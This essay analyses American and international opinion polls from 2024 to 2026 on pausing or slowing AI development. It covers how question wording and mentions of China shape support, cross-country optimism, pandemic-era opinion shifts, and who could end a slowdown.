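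Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults what American AI companies should do, giving them four options. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down.

A year earlier, support for a full stop had appeared twice as high. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, surveyed about 2,000 American adults and found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose one option, and most of those who wanted restraint chose slowing development over stopping it. This difference in wording is a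 more likely explanation for the gap than a change in opinion, because the incidents of summer 2026 should have made stopping more popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, likewise reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

A pause has fewer firm supporters than a poll on a pause alone suggests. In an emergency, some supporters would probably accept a slower restart as a compromise.

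### What happens when a question names a cost

Caution is easy to favor when a question doesn't mention its downsides, so several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and something else they might want. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead of rivals such as China. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

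Other polls asked about foreign competition. In June 2024, AIPI asked about being the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to TIME. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that contrasted a careful approach with rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A few months later, another Fox News poll asked only about the speed at which the country was adopting AI. On April 3–7, 2026, Change Research, the firm Swartz works for, asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead.

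| Poll | What people might give up | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | Nothing mentioned | 64% ("too fast") | 8% ("too slow") |
| Fox News, early 2026 | Nothing mentioned | About 60% ("too quickly") | 6% ("too slowly") |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Faster development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Faster development | 86% | 9% |
| TIME, June 2024 | Being first | 75% in each party | – |
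| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly the lead over China | A majority | A minority |

Surprisingly, caution gets more support in most of the questions that mention a drawback to it. The main reason is probably the choice of answers. In the plain questions, people content with the present pace can say so. When they have to choose between care and speed, most seem to choose care. The two Fox polls fit this explanation, since about three in ten voters called the pace right when they had that option. But the share choosing speed also rose, from 6 to about 20 percent, so the mention of China may have persuaded some people.

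The wording can also favor one side. AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few voters would oppose. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid development at home was the greater risk to American safety, and a plurality chose Chinese leadership. The group concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, though rapid development remained a minority position.

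A politician who wanted to end a slowdown would therefore do better to call it dangerous than expensive. To measure how much that helps, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one half, because comparing different polls cannot isolate the effect.

The questions in the table also describe slower development only in the abstract, and none asks people to accept a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension. The CBS poll found Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances, so mentioning delayed cures might reduce support for a slowdown more than mentioning China does.

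### Who expects most from AI

People in many middle-income countries are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of people in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39 percent of Americans and 36 percent of Dutch people agreed. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents are more urban and educated than the general population.

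Aging does not explain well why countries differ in their attitudes to AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Italy already has one of the world's oldest populations and South Korea's is aging fast, so a shortage of workers does not by itself make people welcome AI.

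Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 American adults, reported that 51 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7 percent expected it to narrow the gap. If the 51 percent are right, a government in a poor country would have reason to demand cheaper access to existing models before asking for better ones.

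### Would people lift a slowdown in an emergency?

None of the surveys described here asked people whether they would lift a slowdown during a pandemic, a war or a recession. The closest large example of the public accepting drastic measures comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when 93 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll supported Britain's first lockdown as it was announced in March 2020.

Such support can fade within months. In the spring of 2020, 67 percent of Americans told Gallup that they would be very likely to stay home for a month if health officials recommended it because of a serious local outbreak. By November, 49 percent said so, although infections were much more common. Pew found that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 43 percent in April 2020 to 29 percent in December 2021.

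If opinion on AI followed the same course, demand for a restart would be strongest in the first weeks of an emergency, when people knew least about whether a new model would help. By the time a company had trained one, many might have changed their minds. A rule that made officials wait a month before approving an emergency training run would have few drawbacks and might prevent a decision they would regret.

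The comparison is limited because governments in 2020 asked people to accept restrictions to avoid danger, whereas restarting frontier training would lift a restriction and accept a new danger. Frightened people might therefore want more caution about AI. Lockdowns also lost support because they disrupted daily life, while most people would hardly notice a slowdown of frontier AI.

### Who feels each need, and who could act on it

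The AP-NORC poll also asked what the US government should prioritize in its approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many rated protecting workers that highly. Most gave the same rating to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. About half gave it to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

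The public sees several of the needs that could end a slowdown differently than economists do. Low productivity may be a reason for more automation, but the truck driver Ron Theusch told the AP that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. Someone considering AI's effect on the environment may think of data centers before new batteries.

Older Americans are the people most likely to need new medicines and care, yet in the early 2026 Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too quickly. But they also care most about the United States leading the world in AI. Pew found that 56 percent of people in that age group considered this extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of adults under 30 and 43 percent of all adults.

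Fear of China could grow quickly, because many people do not know who is ahead. In the same survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China's AI was more advanced, 12 percent thought America's was, and a third were not sure. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reported similar views from 18,000 people in 15 countries, most of whom thought China was ahead in capability. Many people would be ready to believe a false report of a Chinese breakthrough.

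In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders decide when training resumes, so patients, pensioners and people in poor countries who want it to resume would have to persuade them, or a government that could put pressure on them.

Voters would have more influence over a law. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could benefit from convincing the public that it has the right approach to AI, because concern about AI is bipartisan. Neither has done so yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Members of Congress could therefore pass a speed limit without going against their own voters, but they could suspend it in a crisis without much fear of losing those voters to the other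 party.

Rivalry with China is the need with the most powerful advocate, Trump. He could press companies to speed up without waiting for public opinion to change, while someone hoping for a new cancer drug has no comparable influence over them.
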